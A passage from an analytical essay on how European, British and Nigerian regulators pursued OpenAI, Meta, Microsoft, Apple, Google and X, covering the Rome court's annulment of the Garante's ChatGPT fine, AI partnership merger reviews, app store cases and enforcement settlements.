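OpenAI supplied the guarantee in May 2025, promising payment of the full €15 million on first demand, so the Garante would almost certainly have received its money if it had won. It had solved the problem of collecting a fine, which defeated the regulators pursuing Clearview and 4chan, but it lost on a question that had not arisen in those cases.

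### Why the case belonged to Ireland

The GDPR does not expressly cover firms that acquire an EU establishment while a case is open. Judge Damiana Colla of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) therefore relied on an opinion that the EDPB adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. She treated the opinion as an authoritative guide, though not as binding legislation, because it helps authorities apply the GDPR uniformly.

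Under the opinion, a firm that sets up its main or only EU establishment during a case benefits from the one-stop-shop. Unless an authority has already adopted a final decision, the case passes to the authority in the country of establishment, which continues it in cooperation with the other authorities. The judge accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024. But it had not reached a final decision by 15 February, so it should have sent the whole case to Ireland.

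The Garante argued that this rule covered only continuing infringements. The data breach was a good example of its point, because a firm must report one within 72 hours, and OpenAI's deadline passed around 23 March 2023, a day before OpenAI Ireland existed. The Garante said that the rules on competence at the time of an infringement that was not continuing should decide who could punish it, and in March 2023 every national authority was competent. It also pointed to a paragraph of the opinion saying that the questions at issue "mainly" concern continuing infringements.

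The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that a long breach is simply more likely to overlap with a change of establishment. She also saw a practical problem with the Garante's approach, because a court would have to examine the breaches to find out whether the regulator had been entitled to examine them. Several authorities might end up with parts of one case, as had happened here. She rejected the argument about timing because the law had been the same throughout. The facts had changed because there was now an Irish establishment, and the opinion set out the consequences.

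She found support in the actions of other authorities, which had opened cases on the same conduct and then sent their files to Ireland. She also found that none of the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop-shop applied. Those exceptions cover cases that affect people in only one country, cases that urgently need provisional measures, and cases that the lead authority decides not to handle.

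One of the judge's supporting arguments is weaker, though her main argument does not depend on it. She cited two rulings of Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, in which the Garante's power depended on the firm having a company or stable organisation in Italy. Taken literally, that would prevent the Garante from fining any firm with no Italian presence, including Clearview, although the GDPR expressly covers some firms outside the EU.

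### What the court did not decide

OpenAI raised ten grounds of challenge, and the judge decided only the first. She did not rule on any of the alleged breaches, the size of the fine or the media campaign. She also left open OpenAI's argument that the Garante had not properly explained why the GDPR applied to the company from ChatGPT's launch. The judgment therefore did not establish that OpenAI obeyed the law, or that launching from the United States put it outside the reach of EU law. Each side had to pay its own legal costs because the questions were new.

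The same month, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon on different grounds. Amazon's earlier appeal had failed in 2025. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the court largely upheld the findings of breach but held that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Luxembourg's regulator can reconsider the penalty, but the Garante cannot set a new fine because, under the Rome ruling, it has no power to impose one.

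### Legal certainty and the chance to change regulator

There is a good case for the ruling. Without a lead authority, OpenAI could have faced separate decisions about the same training data from regulators in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU plus three neighbours. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) stresses that the court's test depends on timing. Anyone can check whether an authority had issued its final decision before the recognition date, but it is much harder to say whether a breach has ended. A firm that trains a model without a legal basis might stop breaking the law when training ends, or might keep breaking it for as long as it offers the model.

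The EDPB also expected its rule to make it more likely that the authority deciding a case could enforce its decision. This aim is sensible because a firm with a real establishment in Ireland, unlike Clearview, has business there that it could lose.

The strongest objection is that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could pursue all of it. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that a lead authority's competence comes from the establishment, so it may not cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing, which the judge quoted, supports their argument. It refers to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. If they are right, nobody can punish breaches from that period.

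One example is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer with no EU establishment, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating. Suppose it opened an EU subsidiary that was recognised as its main establishment a month before one of those authorities issued a fine. On the Rome court's reasoning, all of them would have to give up their cases, even if the new lead authority could not punish what had already happened elsewhere.

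The Garante's reading also has some support from the EDPB, whose ChatGPT task force said in May 2024 that authorities should transfer pending cases for breaches of a "continuing or continuous nature". The judge did not discuss this. But Christakis and Monga go too far when they write that she erased the distinction between finished and continuing breaches "without examining it". She gave several reasons for rejecting the distinction, though she did not classify OpenAI's breaches as finished or continuing.

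Their objection is most convincing for the unreported data breach, which was over before OpenAI Ireland existed. It is less convincing for training, privacy information and age checks, because some of that conduct may have continued after February 2024, and Ireland could at least pursue the later part. The court could have let the Garante keep only the data breach claim. That would have closed the most obvious gap, but it would have split the case.

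Changing regulator mid-case also has drawbacks for the firm, which must create a genuine establishment and so bring staff and assets within a European regulator's reach. The firm cannot escape a decision that an authority has already made, and national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures, similar to the step that worked best against ChatGPT.

However, the firm may gain time while the new authority starts work. Ireland had imposed about €2.8 billion in GDPR fines by July 2024, more than any other EU country. But the privacy group noyb said in September 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of its fines on major companies, with billions still under appeal.

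### What Italy and Ireland have done since

When the ruling came out, the Garante said it needed to see the reasons before deciding whether to appeal. An appeal to the Court of Cassation was still possible in early June 2026, according to PPC Land, but none is known. The web page for the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) now shows only a notice that the authority has "temporarily removed" the decision because of the judgment.

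ADVANT Nctm presumed that Ireland would take up the alleged breaches, and wrote that the file "merely changes hands". No Irish inquiry into ChatGPT's launch is publicly known, though Ireland's regulator does investigate generative AI. In February 2026 it opened an inquiry into sexualised images made with X's Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also settled at least one person's complaint against OpenAI. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes how someone asked OpenAI in June 2023 for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models. Dissatisfied with the reply, the person complained in October to the Dutch authority, which sent the complaint to Ireland in April 2024. The Irish regulator wrote to OpenAI that September.

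OpenAI then supplied the personal data it held but said it could not find everything about one person in its training data, which has no index linking information to identities. It had searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing. It promised to filter the complainant's verified data out of future training. The complainant had objected that the system still did not make their data easily accessible, but did not reply when the regulator asked whether they accepted the outcome. The regulator treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed it in May 2025.

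Ireland thus dealt with a request that OpenAI had received eight months before the Irish recognition. This weakens the idea that Ireland can do nothing about earlier events, but does not refute it, because a failure to hand over data, unlike a missed 72-hour deadline, continues until the firm hands the data over. The settlement also left open whether OpenAI's training was lawful.

### Other fines on generative AI firms

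Commentators have called the OpenAI fine the only one of its kind, which is accurate only if that kind is defined narrowly. In *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, Newman (2026) calls it the first GDPR fine on a generative AI developer. The Cross-Border Data Forum calls it the only final GDPR action concerning the period when firms launched generative AI to the public. Privacy authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states had also examined ChatGPT, but by March 2026 none had published a final decision about its launch.

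In April 2025 the Garante fined another generative AI firm, Luka, €5 million. Luka is the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), summarises the decision without naming the company. The Garante found that Luka had breached GDPR provisions including two it had also used against OpenAI over age checks. It had first restricted Replika in February 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so even the claim about the launch period holds only if it refers to ChatGPT.

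Luka challenged the fine and asked a court to suspend it, but the result is not known. Even if Luka opened an EU office now, the Rome ruling would not help it, because the Garante has already adopted its final decision.

The Garante has also continued to act against firms with no EU establishment. In October 2025 it provisionally restricted a British Virgin Islands company whose service turned photographs of clothed people into nude images. In February 2025, EU privacy authorities had agreed to widen the ChatGPT task force to cover generative AI firms outside the one-stop-shop. The authorities share information through the task force, but each keeps its own competence, so a firm that later opens an EU office could still put the authorities' unfinished cases at risk.

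### The WhatsApp case

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, could easily reach Meta, which had an Italian subsidiary with a turnover of €61.7 million in 2024. The AGCM estimated the whole group's Italian turnover at about €400 million.

Meta added its AI assistant to WhatsApp in March 2025. The AGCM suspected that Meta was using its dominance in messaging to impose the assistant on users, and in July it opened an investigation in "close cooperation" with the European Commission, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority launches investigation into Meta*.

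Meta then introduced new business terms on 15 October that shut rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. The AGCM widened its case to cover the terms (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority opens procedure for the adoption of interim measures*, 2025). In December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the investigation continued (AGCM, *A576*, 2025).

The Commission opened its own investigation that month but did not extend it to Italy, where the AGCM was already acting, until April 2026. Under EU competition law, a national authority loses the power to apply the EU's rules to a case once the Commission opens proceedings on it. MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) summarises the AGCM's closing statement as saying that the authority ended its case because it had lost jurisdiction. Armellini (2026), in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, reported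 the closure on 8 June and gave the same reason.

On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival assistants' free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. Meta had readmitted them in March but charged a fee, which the Commission thought had the same practical effect as a ban. The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

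The AGCM therefore passed its complaint about the business terms to an authority with wider powers rather than dropping it. That authority was already investigating the same conduct and protected rivals across the EEA. In the ChatGPT case, the regulator changed because OpenAI had a new establishment, whether or not Ireland was already investigating. The Garante refused to pass on the breaches it considered finished, and lost in court on those. It passed on the continuing ones, but no result is publicly known.

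Part of the AGCM's case may still have been lost in the transfer. The AGCM originally complained that Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp and given it more prominence than competing services. The Commission's June announcement describes an investigation into rivals' access and says work on "all parts of the case" continues, but it doesn't list those parts. If the Commission is not examining how Meta promotes its own assistant, nobody has been investigating that complaint since the AGCM closed its case.

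## Competition reviews of AI partnerships and app stores

The Garante lost its ChatGPT case because it no longer had competence over OpenAI. Merger law similarly lets competition authorities review a deal only if it passes certain tests of size and control. In 2024 and 2025, authorities in the EU, Germany and Britain applied these tests to deals between large American technology companies and AI developers. Most reviews ended without a finding on whether the deal harmed competition. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all do a lot of business in Europe, so the authorities' power to compel them was not in doubt.

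Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) carried out most of these reviews. In August 2024 it also closed two long-running cases against Apple and Google over their app stores, because it expected to gain stronger powers over large digital companies.

### When an authority may review a deal

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can send a deal for in-depth investigation only if three conditions hold:

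- Two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", usually because one has gained some control over the other.
- The target's UK turnover is above a threshold (£70 million in 2024), or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal has increased their share.
- If the deal is already complete, no more than four months have passed since completion or since the main facts came to light, whichever is later.

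*Open and shut*, a note on the OpenAI case by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets out three levels of control. A company has material influence over another if it can sway the other's commercial policy, for example because the other depends on it for computing power. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it holds a majority of the votes. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

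Suppose that in 2024 a company with 30% of British chatbot use bought a startup with 1% and no UK revenue. The deal would fail the turnover test, but the CMA could still investigate because the buyer's share would rise to 31%. If the startup instead made something the buyer did not sell, the deal would fail both tests, however promising the startup was.

EU merger law relies mainly on turnover. Germany also has a test based on the price of the deal, for valuable companies that do not yet earn much. This difference has led to different results, even for the same deal.

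| Deal | Authority and date | Test that decided the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | CMA, 4 September 2024 | Share of supply (met) | Reviewed and cleared |
| Microsoft and Inflection | European Commission, 18 September 2024 | Member states' power to refer the deal | No decision |
| Amazon and Anthropic | CMA, 27 September 2024 | Turnover and share of supply | No power to review |
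| Google and Anthropic | CMA, 19 November 2024 | Material influence | No power to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection | German authority, 29 November 2024 | Substantial operations in Germany | No power to review |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | CMA, 5 March 2025 | Rise from material influence to de facto control | No power to review |

### Microsoft and Inflection at the European Commission

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two founders of Inflection, an American startup with a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft also offered jobs to most of the other staff, paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid the company and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. Microsoft did not buy Inflection, which kept Pi and shifted its focus to business customers. Competition lawyers call this kind of deal an "acqui-hire".

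The European Commission (2024) still considered it a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in AI models and chatbots. But the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, so in July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, and seven did. That article lets a state ask the Commission to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between member states and threatens competition on its territory.

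On 3 September the EU's highest court ruled against the Commission in a different case, over gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-test developer. The Commission had been accepting referrals from national authorities that had no power to review the deals themselves. Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024) explains that the ruling overturned this policy. A state could now refer a deal only if its own merger law covered it. All seven states withdrew their requests over Inflection, and on 18 September, a day before its deadline, the Commission announced that it would take no decision.

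The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, was one of the seven. In the ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, its chair, Martijn Snoep, said that it "remains to be seen" whether the deal would harm Dutch consumers and businesses, which was why the ACM had wanted an investigation. Snoep asked for a "call-in power", which would let the ACM pick out worrying deals below the thresholds and either review them itself or refer them to Brussels.

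The states chose to withdraw only in a formal sense, because the Commission could no longer have accepted their requests. Legal reach explains this outcome better than the other four explanations. But the gap in the law did not depend on Microsoft being foreign, since a deal of the same size between two European companies would also have escaped review.

### Too few users in Germany

After the Commission stepped aside, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, examined whether it could review the Inflection deal alone. Under German law it can review a merger worth more than €400 million even if the target earns little, provided the target has substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) records that the deal was a merger and exceeded the €400 million threshold. But Pi had too few German users,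 so the authority ended its proceedings.

The Bundeskartellamt would have risked another defeat in court by interpreting the test broadly again. According to LexBlog, a higher court in Düsseldorf had already held that the authority lacked jurisdiction over Meta's purchase of the software company Kustomer, also for lack of substantial activities in Germany.

Noerr's *Aqui-hire* reports that the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, has proposed lowering the value threshold to €300 million and counting a company's potential or future operations in Germany. The Inflection deal already exceeded the current threshold, so lowering it would have made no difference. Counting future operations might have brought the deal under German merger control, but companies would find it harder to know in advance which deals to notify.

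### Britain's review of the Inflection deal

The CMA decided its own Inflection case on 4 September 2024, the day after the Illumina ruling, which did not bind the CMA. Microsoft argued that there had been no merger because it had acquired only "bare assets", such as staff, that any employer could find on the open market. Each employee had chosen whether to accept Microsoft's offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted.

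British courts deal with this argument by asking whether the buyer obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying equipment separately. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (CMA, 2024) concluded that Microsoft had. Almost the whole team arrived together, with shared knowledge and established projects, and the licence let them keep using their earlier work. The CMA considered that transferring such a team could count as a merger even without the licence.

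Inflection's UK turnover was too low to give the CMA jurisdiction, so jurisdiction depended on share of supply. The CMA counted British visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Counted this way, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of visits, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed no more than five percentage points.

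Pi's audience was small in both countries, but Britain had jurisdiction and Germany did not. German law required Inflection itself to have substantial local operations, while British law only required Pi to add something to Microsoft's already large share. The CMA also has wide discretion over which products to count and how to measure them, which helps it review purchases of small foreign companies but makes the test less predictable. Microsoft objected that the web data had many technical limitations. The CMA accepted that the figures left out visits through apps, but still thought them good enough to decide jurisdiction.

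The CMA then cleared the deal on its merits. Pi had not sustained any growth in users, and competitors saw little threat in its emphasis on emotional intelligence. They could copy its features if customers came to want them. The CMA examined worldwide competition in chatbots and AI models, so its findings suggest that the EU may not have missed much by dropping its review, though the Commission could have weighed the evidence differently.

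The CMA extended its deadline to cover the period from 9 May to 12 June 2024 because the companies had failed to comply with its information notices, so their late answers did not reduce the time it had to reach a decision. An automatic extension is useful against a company that wants a decision, but it would not have worked against 4chan, which was content to wait.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Before his return, Microsoft said it would hire him and any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. The CMA suspected that Microsoft's control over OpenAI had grown and opened an investigation on 8 December.

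The CMA took 15 months to decide that it had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. According to its decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and it was too late to review that step. In 2019 the CMA had not thought the investment worth investigating because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about a further deal, which included a $10 billion investment. The CMA again declined to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft's influence had probably not changed. By 2025 it could review the partnership only if Microsoft's material influence had grown into de facto control, and it found that this had not happened.

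The evidence on Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was mixed. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, and had been its exclusive supplier of computing power. But Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, and OpenAI's non-profit parent controlled the company's management. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence. In a later submission, it identified five critical inputs that Microsoft could potentially use to influence it, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them.

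In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusivity over most of OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. The CMA gave this change particular weight. It concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA added that it had not found the partnership to be free of competition concerns.

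The four-month limit is a problem when partnerships develop over several years, because the authority has to act while the AI developer is young and there is little evidence of harm. If the authority waits until the partnership matters, it may have to prove a further increase in control, and the CMA said there was no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. The length of the investigation may also have affected the outcome, since a decision in 2024 would have dealt with the older contracts, under which OpenAI depended more on Microsoft. The CMA might still have reached the same conclusion.

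### The Amazon and Google stakes in Anthropic

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and become its main cloud provider. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million. The CMA also tried various descriptions and measures but found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25% in the UK. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

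The CMA decided the Google case on the ground that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), named after Google's parent company, records that Google held only non-voting shares and had no seat on Anthropic's board. Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA also considered Anthropic's use of Google's computing power and cloud marketplace, and searched the companies' internal documents for other signs of influence. Anthropic's turnover was again too low, and the CMA left open whether the companies met the share of supply test.

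Google had obtained its consultation rights in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only on 18 April 2024, and only because it was investigating Amazon's stake in Anthropic. Merger law offers some protection against such secrecy because the four-month time limit for a completed deal does not start until the main facts become known, but the CMA still has to discover them.

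The CMA had decided more quickly on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer. It launched its formal inquiry on 16 May 2024 and decided the next day that the partnership did not qualify for review, according to its *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024).

### Closing the app store cases to use a stronger power

The CMA brought its app store cases under the Competition Act 1998, and thresholds did not prevent it from doing so. The Act bans a dominant company from abusing its position. The CMA opened its Apple case in March 2021 and its Google case in June 2022. Both companies required developers of digital content, such as games and subscriptions, to take payments through the app store's own system. Apple charged a 30% commission on most of these payments.

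In April 2023 Google offered to let British developers use other payment systems. It would reduce its fee by four percentage points for developers who offered another system alongside Google's, and by three for those who stopped using Google's altogether. Of the 43 respondents to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)'s consultation, only three supported the offer. Others said that the reduction might not cover the cost of running another system and that the screens Google wanted to show could put customers off. In its *Decision not to accept commitments*, dated 21 August 2024, the CMA rejected the offer because developers might not have a realistic chance to switch.

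The CMA closed both cases that month on the grounds that they were no longer an "administrative priority". It gave nearly identical reasons in *Case 60015*, on Apple, and *Case 51183*, on Google. It had not yet issued formal charges in either case, so a decision could take a long time. Even if it won, it could order changes only to the specific conduct it had found unlawful.

The CMA expected to do better under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, which had become law in May 2024. The Act lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. It can then set rules for the company, called conduct requirements, without first proving that the company broke competition law. But the new powers were not yet in force, and the CMA said it had not decided which companies to investigate.

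The British competition authority also said that its concerns remained and that it could reopen the cases. They still count as dropped under the test in the first section, because Apple and Google could continue as before. No British regulator took over the app store complaint straight away, whereas the Italian authority had handed its WhatsApp case to a regulator that was already investigating Meta.

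### What the CMA did with its new powers

The CMA began investigating Google's mobile platform under the new Act on 23 January 2025 (CMA, *Google's mobile platform*, 2025) and consulted on Apple's at the same time. It issued its final decision on Apple on 22 October (CMA, *Apple's mobile platform*). It designated both companies. The designations cover operating systems and browsers as well as app stores, so they are much broader than the old cases.

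The first measures for the app stores were voluntary. In February 2026 the CMA announced that Apple and Google had offered commitments on how they review and rank apps and use developers' data. The CMA's *Improving the way Apple and Google deliver app store services* (2026) lists clearer explanations for app rejections and a way for developers to appeal. Apple's *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026) also covers how developers can ask for access to features of its operating systems. Apple's commitments took effect on 1 April.

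The CMA acknowledged that most respondents had opposed using commitments, but called commitments "the swiftest and most pragmatic means" of addressing developers' concerns. It decided not to prioritise conduct requirements in the same areas, according to Digital Policy Alert. A critic quoted by Computer Weekly objected that the commitments "largely codify what the companies already say they do" and rely more on monitoring than enforcement.

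The commitments do not address the old cases' complaint about payments. The CMA is addressing part of that complaint through "steering", telling users about offers outside the app and sending them there to buy. In June 2026 it proposed a conduct requirement on Apple's rules that limit or prevent steering, and in August it published responses to its steering proposals. In October it proposed another requirement, which would give developers fair access to the iPhone's NFC chip, the short-range radio used for contactless payments.

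### Whether closing the cases paid off

The new powers had not produced a better result on payments by August 2026. The steering rules were still only proposals, two years after the CMA closed the old cases and more than five years after it opened the Apple case. Developers had gained more predictable app reviews, but no right to use another payment system. Google's 2023 offer would have given them that right, though the CMA had good reason to think few could have used it.

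The old cases might not have produced anything sooner. After more than three years, the CMA had not charged Apple. It would still have had to issue charges, consider Apple's response and reach a decision, which Apple could then have challenged in court. Winning would have given the CMA an order about one set of payment terms. A conduct requirement can cover more behaviour, and the CMA can revise it as the companies change their rules.

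By closing the cases so early, the CMA gave up the chance of a formal finding that Apple or Google had broken the law, and for about five months it had no open investigation of either app store. Keeping the cases open until it had designated the companies might have given it more leverage in negotiations. But the same officials would probably have had to work on both the cases and the designations, and the companies could have argued that they faced two investigations of the same conduct. It was reasonable to close the cases in the expectation of using a stronger power. Developers will benefit only if the CMA turns its steering proposals into binding rules that are better than Google's rejected offer.

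### The British government's push for growth

Critics had a different explanation for the CMA's restraint. heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI* reports that, about six weeks before the OpenAI decision, the British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The campaign group Foxglove connected the two events. The Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* says that the group called the CMA "defanged" and pointed to the government's call for regulators to help economic growth.

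This pressure came from the regulator's own government, so it does not fit the fifth explanation, which concerns the firm's home state. Instructions given in 2025 also cannot explain the CMA's 2024 decisions, including its reviews of Inflection and Anthropic and its closure of the app store cases.

The OpenAI decision is harder to judge, but the legal test is enough to explain it. Microsoft had just loosened its hold on OpenAI's computing supply, and the CMA had declined to investigate the partnership for much the same reason in early 2023, long before the change of chair. Political pressure may still have made the CMA less willing to pursue a borderline case. The decision came soon after the change of chair, and the lack of a clear line between influence and control gave the CMA some freedom in how to decide. However, Gurr's background at Amazon is weak evidence of a motive to help Microsoft,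 because the two companies are main rivals in cloud computing.

Pressure for growth is more likely to have influenced the app store commitments. The CMA had already designated both companies, so no threshold prevented it from proposing binding rules on app review and ranking. It chose voluntary commitments against the wishes of most respondents, and said that they would "boost the UK's app economy". Speed was still an advantage, since the commitments took effect less than six months after the CMA designated Apple.

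The CMA is still pursuing binding rules. Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* describes the CMA's first conduct requirements for Google, which are separate from the app store commitments. The CMA's proposals on steering and contactless payments would bind Apple. The government's instructions may therefore have affected which problems the CMA left to voluntary commitments, but they did not stop it from regulating either company.

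## Settlements with X, Meta and TikTok in Ireland, Nigeria and the United States

Many regulators end cases on agreed terms, as the CMA did when it accepted promises from Apple and Google. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a regulator settled because it was winning or because it expected to lose. Ireland's privacy regulator settled with X in 2024, Nigeria's settled with Meta in 2025, and the US Justice Department settled with TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, in 2026.

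One way to judge a settlement is to compare its terms with what the regulator first demanded and what the law already required. A fine is a clear gain if the company pays it. A promise to obey the law adds little unless it is more specific than the law or easier to enforce. Most settlements set no precedent, and the regulator may give something up, such as the right to bring the same case again.

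### X's undertaking on Grok

In the spring and summer of 2024, X used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the AI chatbot built into its platform. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is X's lead regulator under the EU's one-stop-shop system. In early August it asked the Irish High Court to stop the training under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets the regulator seek an urgent order against the use of personal data. According to NDTV, the DPC said this was the first time a lead EU authority had taken such action against an online platform.

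At a hearing on 8 August, before the court had ruled, X gave an undertaking to suspend the processing and said it would do so at 10.30 the next morning, The Journal reported. On 4 September X agreed to keep to the undertaking permanently, and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X also committed to delete the data, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024).

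The DPC therefore changed X's conduct within days and closed the case within a month. Italy's Garante had also acted quickly against ChatGPT, but a court later annulled its fine. The DPC had a local company to sue, X's Irish subsidiary, Twitter International Unlimited Company. X also made its promise to a court, so breaking it could put the company in contempt.

### What the undertaking left open

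The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) describes an undertaking that covers only EU and EEA users' public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024. BNN Bloomberg described it more broadly, writing that X had agreed to stop using Europeans' personal information to train Grok, but the published terms do not prevent X from training on posts it collected later.

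They do not mention any model that X had already trained, either. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its predictions of the text it is shown, and deleting the text afterwards does not change those numbers. To remove the influence of the posts, X would probably have had to retrain the model without them or go back to an earlier version, and nothing published suggests that it promised to do either.

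The court also never decided whether X had been entitled to use the posts. The DPC instead asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the board issued in December 2024. The board accepted that a developer may sometimes train on personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. It also said that regulators may in some cases order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully. The board left national authorities to apply these principles to particular companies, so its opinion did not settle the question about Grok.

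In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. This inquiry shows the limits of the settlement, because the DPC had to return to the same practice seven months after the court case ended. The inquiry into sexualised images followed in February 2026. Neither inquiry has produced a publicly known finding.

The DPC gave up very little by settling with X. It ended its application for an emergency order but kept its power to investigate whether X had broken the law. The settlement was a good result for an emergency measure, because a court order might have lasted only until the DPC finished an inquiry, and the judge could have refused to grant one.

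### Nigeria's $220 million penalty on Meta

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy in May 2021, according to *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), an analysis by the free expression campaign group ARTICLE 19. The FCCPC worked with the country's privacy regulator for 38 months. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, proposed remedies in April 2024, but the FCCPC considered them inadequate and imposed a $220 million penalty on the two companies on 19 July.

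JURIST's *Nigeria consumer protection agency fines Meta $220M for data privacy violations* (2024) lists five breaches, including sharing Nigerians' data without authorisation, abusing a dominant position and treating Nigerians worse than other users. The FCCPC's acting head, Adamu Abdullahi, explained the unequal treatment at a news conference, saying that people who joined WhatsApp in Nigeria found they had agreed to share their data, while people elsewhere could choose whether to (Quick News Africa, *$200m fine on Meta, WhatsApp, based on discriminatory practices*).

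This framing was useful because the FCCPC could point to choices that Meta already gave people in other countries. Anyone could check the sign-up screens without access to Meta's servers, and Meta could hardly argue that offering a choice was impossible. British Columbia's privacy commissioner had made a similar argument when he asked why Clearview could not do for his province what it had offered to do for Illinois.

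Meta and WhatsApp appealed to Nigeria's Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal, which ruled on 25 April 2025. It upheld the penalty and awarded the regulator another $35,000 for the cost of the investigation (FCCPC, 2025). The tribunal found that the companies had had ample opportunity to respond, rejecting their argument that they did not get a fair hearing. It also held that the FCCPC could deal with privacy even though Nigeria has a separate privacy regulator, because the competition and consumer statute applies in regulated industries too. The tribunal sided with Meta on one point, setting aside the seventh of the FCCPC's orders for lack of a sufficient legal basis.

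The companies had 60 days to pay (Onyekachi, *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine*, 2025). WhatsApp said it would appeal and ask for the order to be put on hold (Nairametrics, *WhatsApp moves to stay tribunal's ruling, appeals FCCPC's $220 million fine*, 2025). It argued that the order misrepresented how the service worked, and that it could not run WhatsApp in Nigeria or anywhere else without Meta's infrastructure (Leadership, *$220m fine judgement will affect our services in Nigeria*).

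### The warning about leaving Nigeria

Meta's best-known threat to leave Nigeria came from a different case. On 18 February 2025, the privacy regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), issued its own orders against Meta after a 17-month investigation. One required Meta to get the NDPC's approval before transferring Nigerians' data abroad.

Meta challenged the orders in the Federal High Court in Abuja. It warned in court papers that it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to reduce the risk of enforcement, according to African Business' *Meta’s Nigerian future in doubt after $280m fines* (2025). The objection had some merit, because a service that keeps its data abroad transfers data every time a Nigerian posts a photograph. A rule requiring approval for transfers could therefore let the regulator block the whole service.

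The FCCPC replied on 3 May as though WhatsApp had made the threat over the $220 million case. In *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (2025), it called the threat "a calculated move aimed at inducing negative public reaction". The title is legally correct, and Canadian judges said much the same when Clearview left their market. But if Meta had also taken its money out of Nigeria, the FCCPC would have had the same trouble collecting its penalty as the European regulators had with Clearview.

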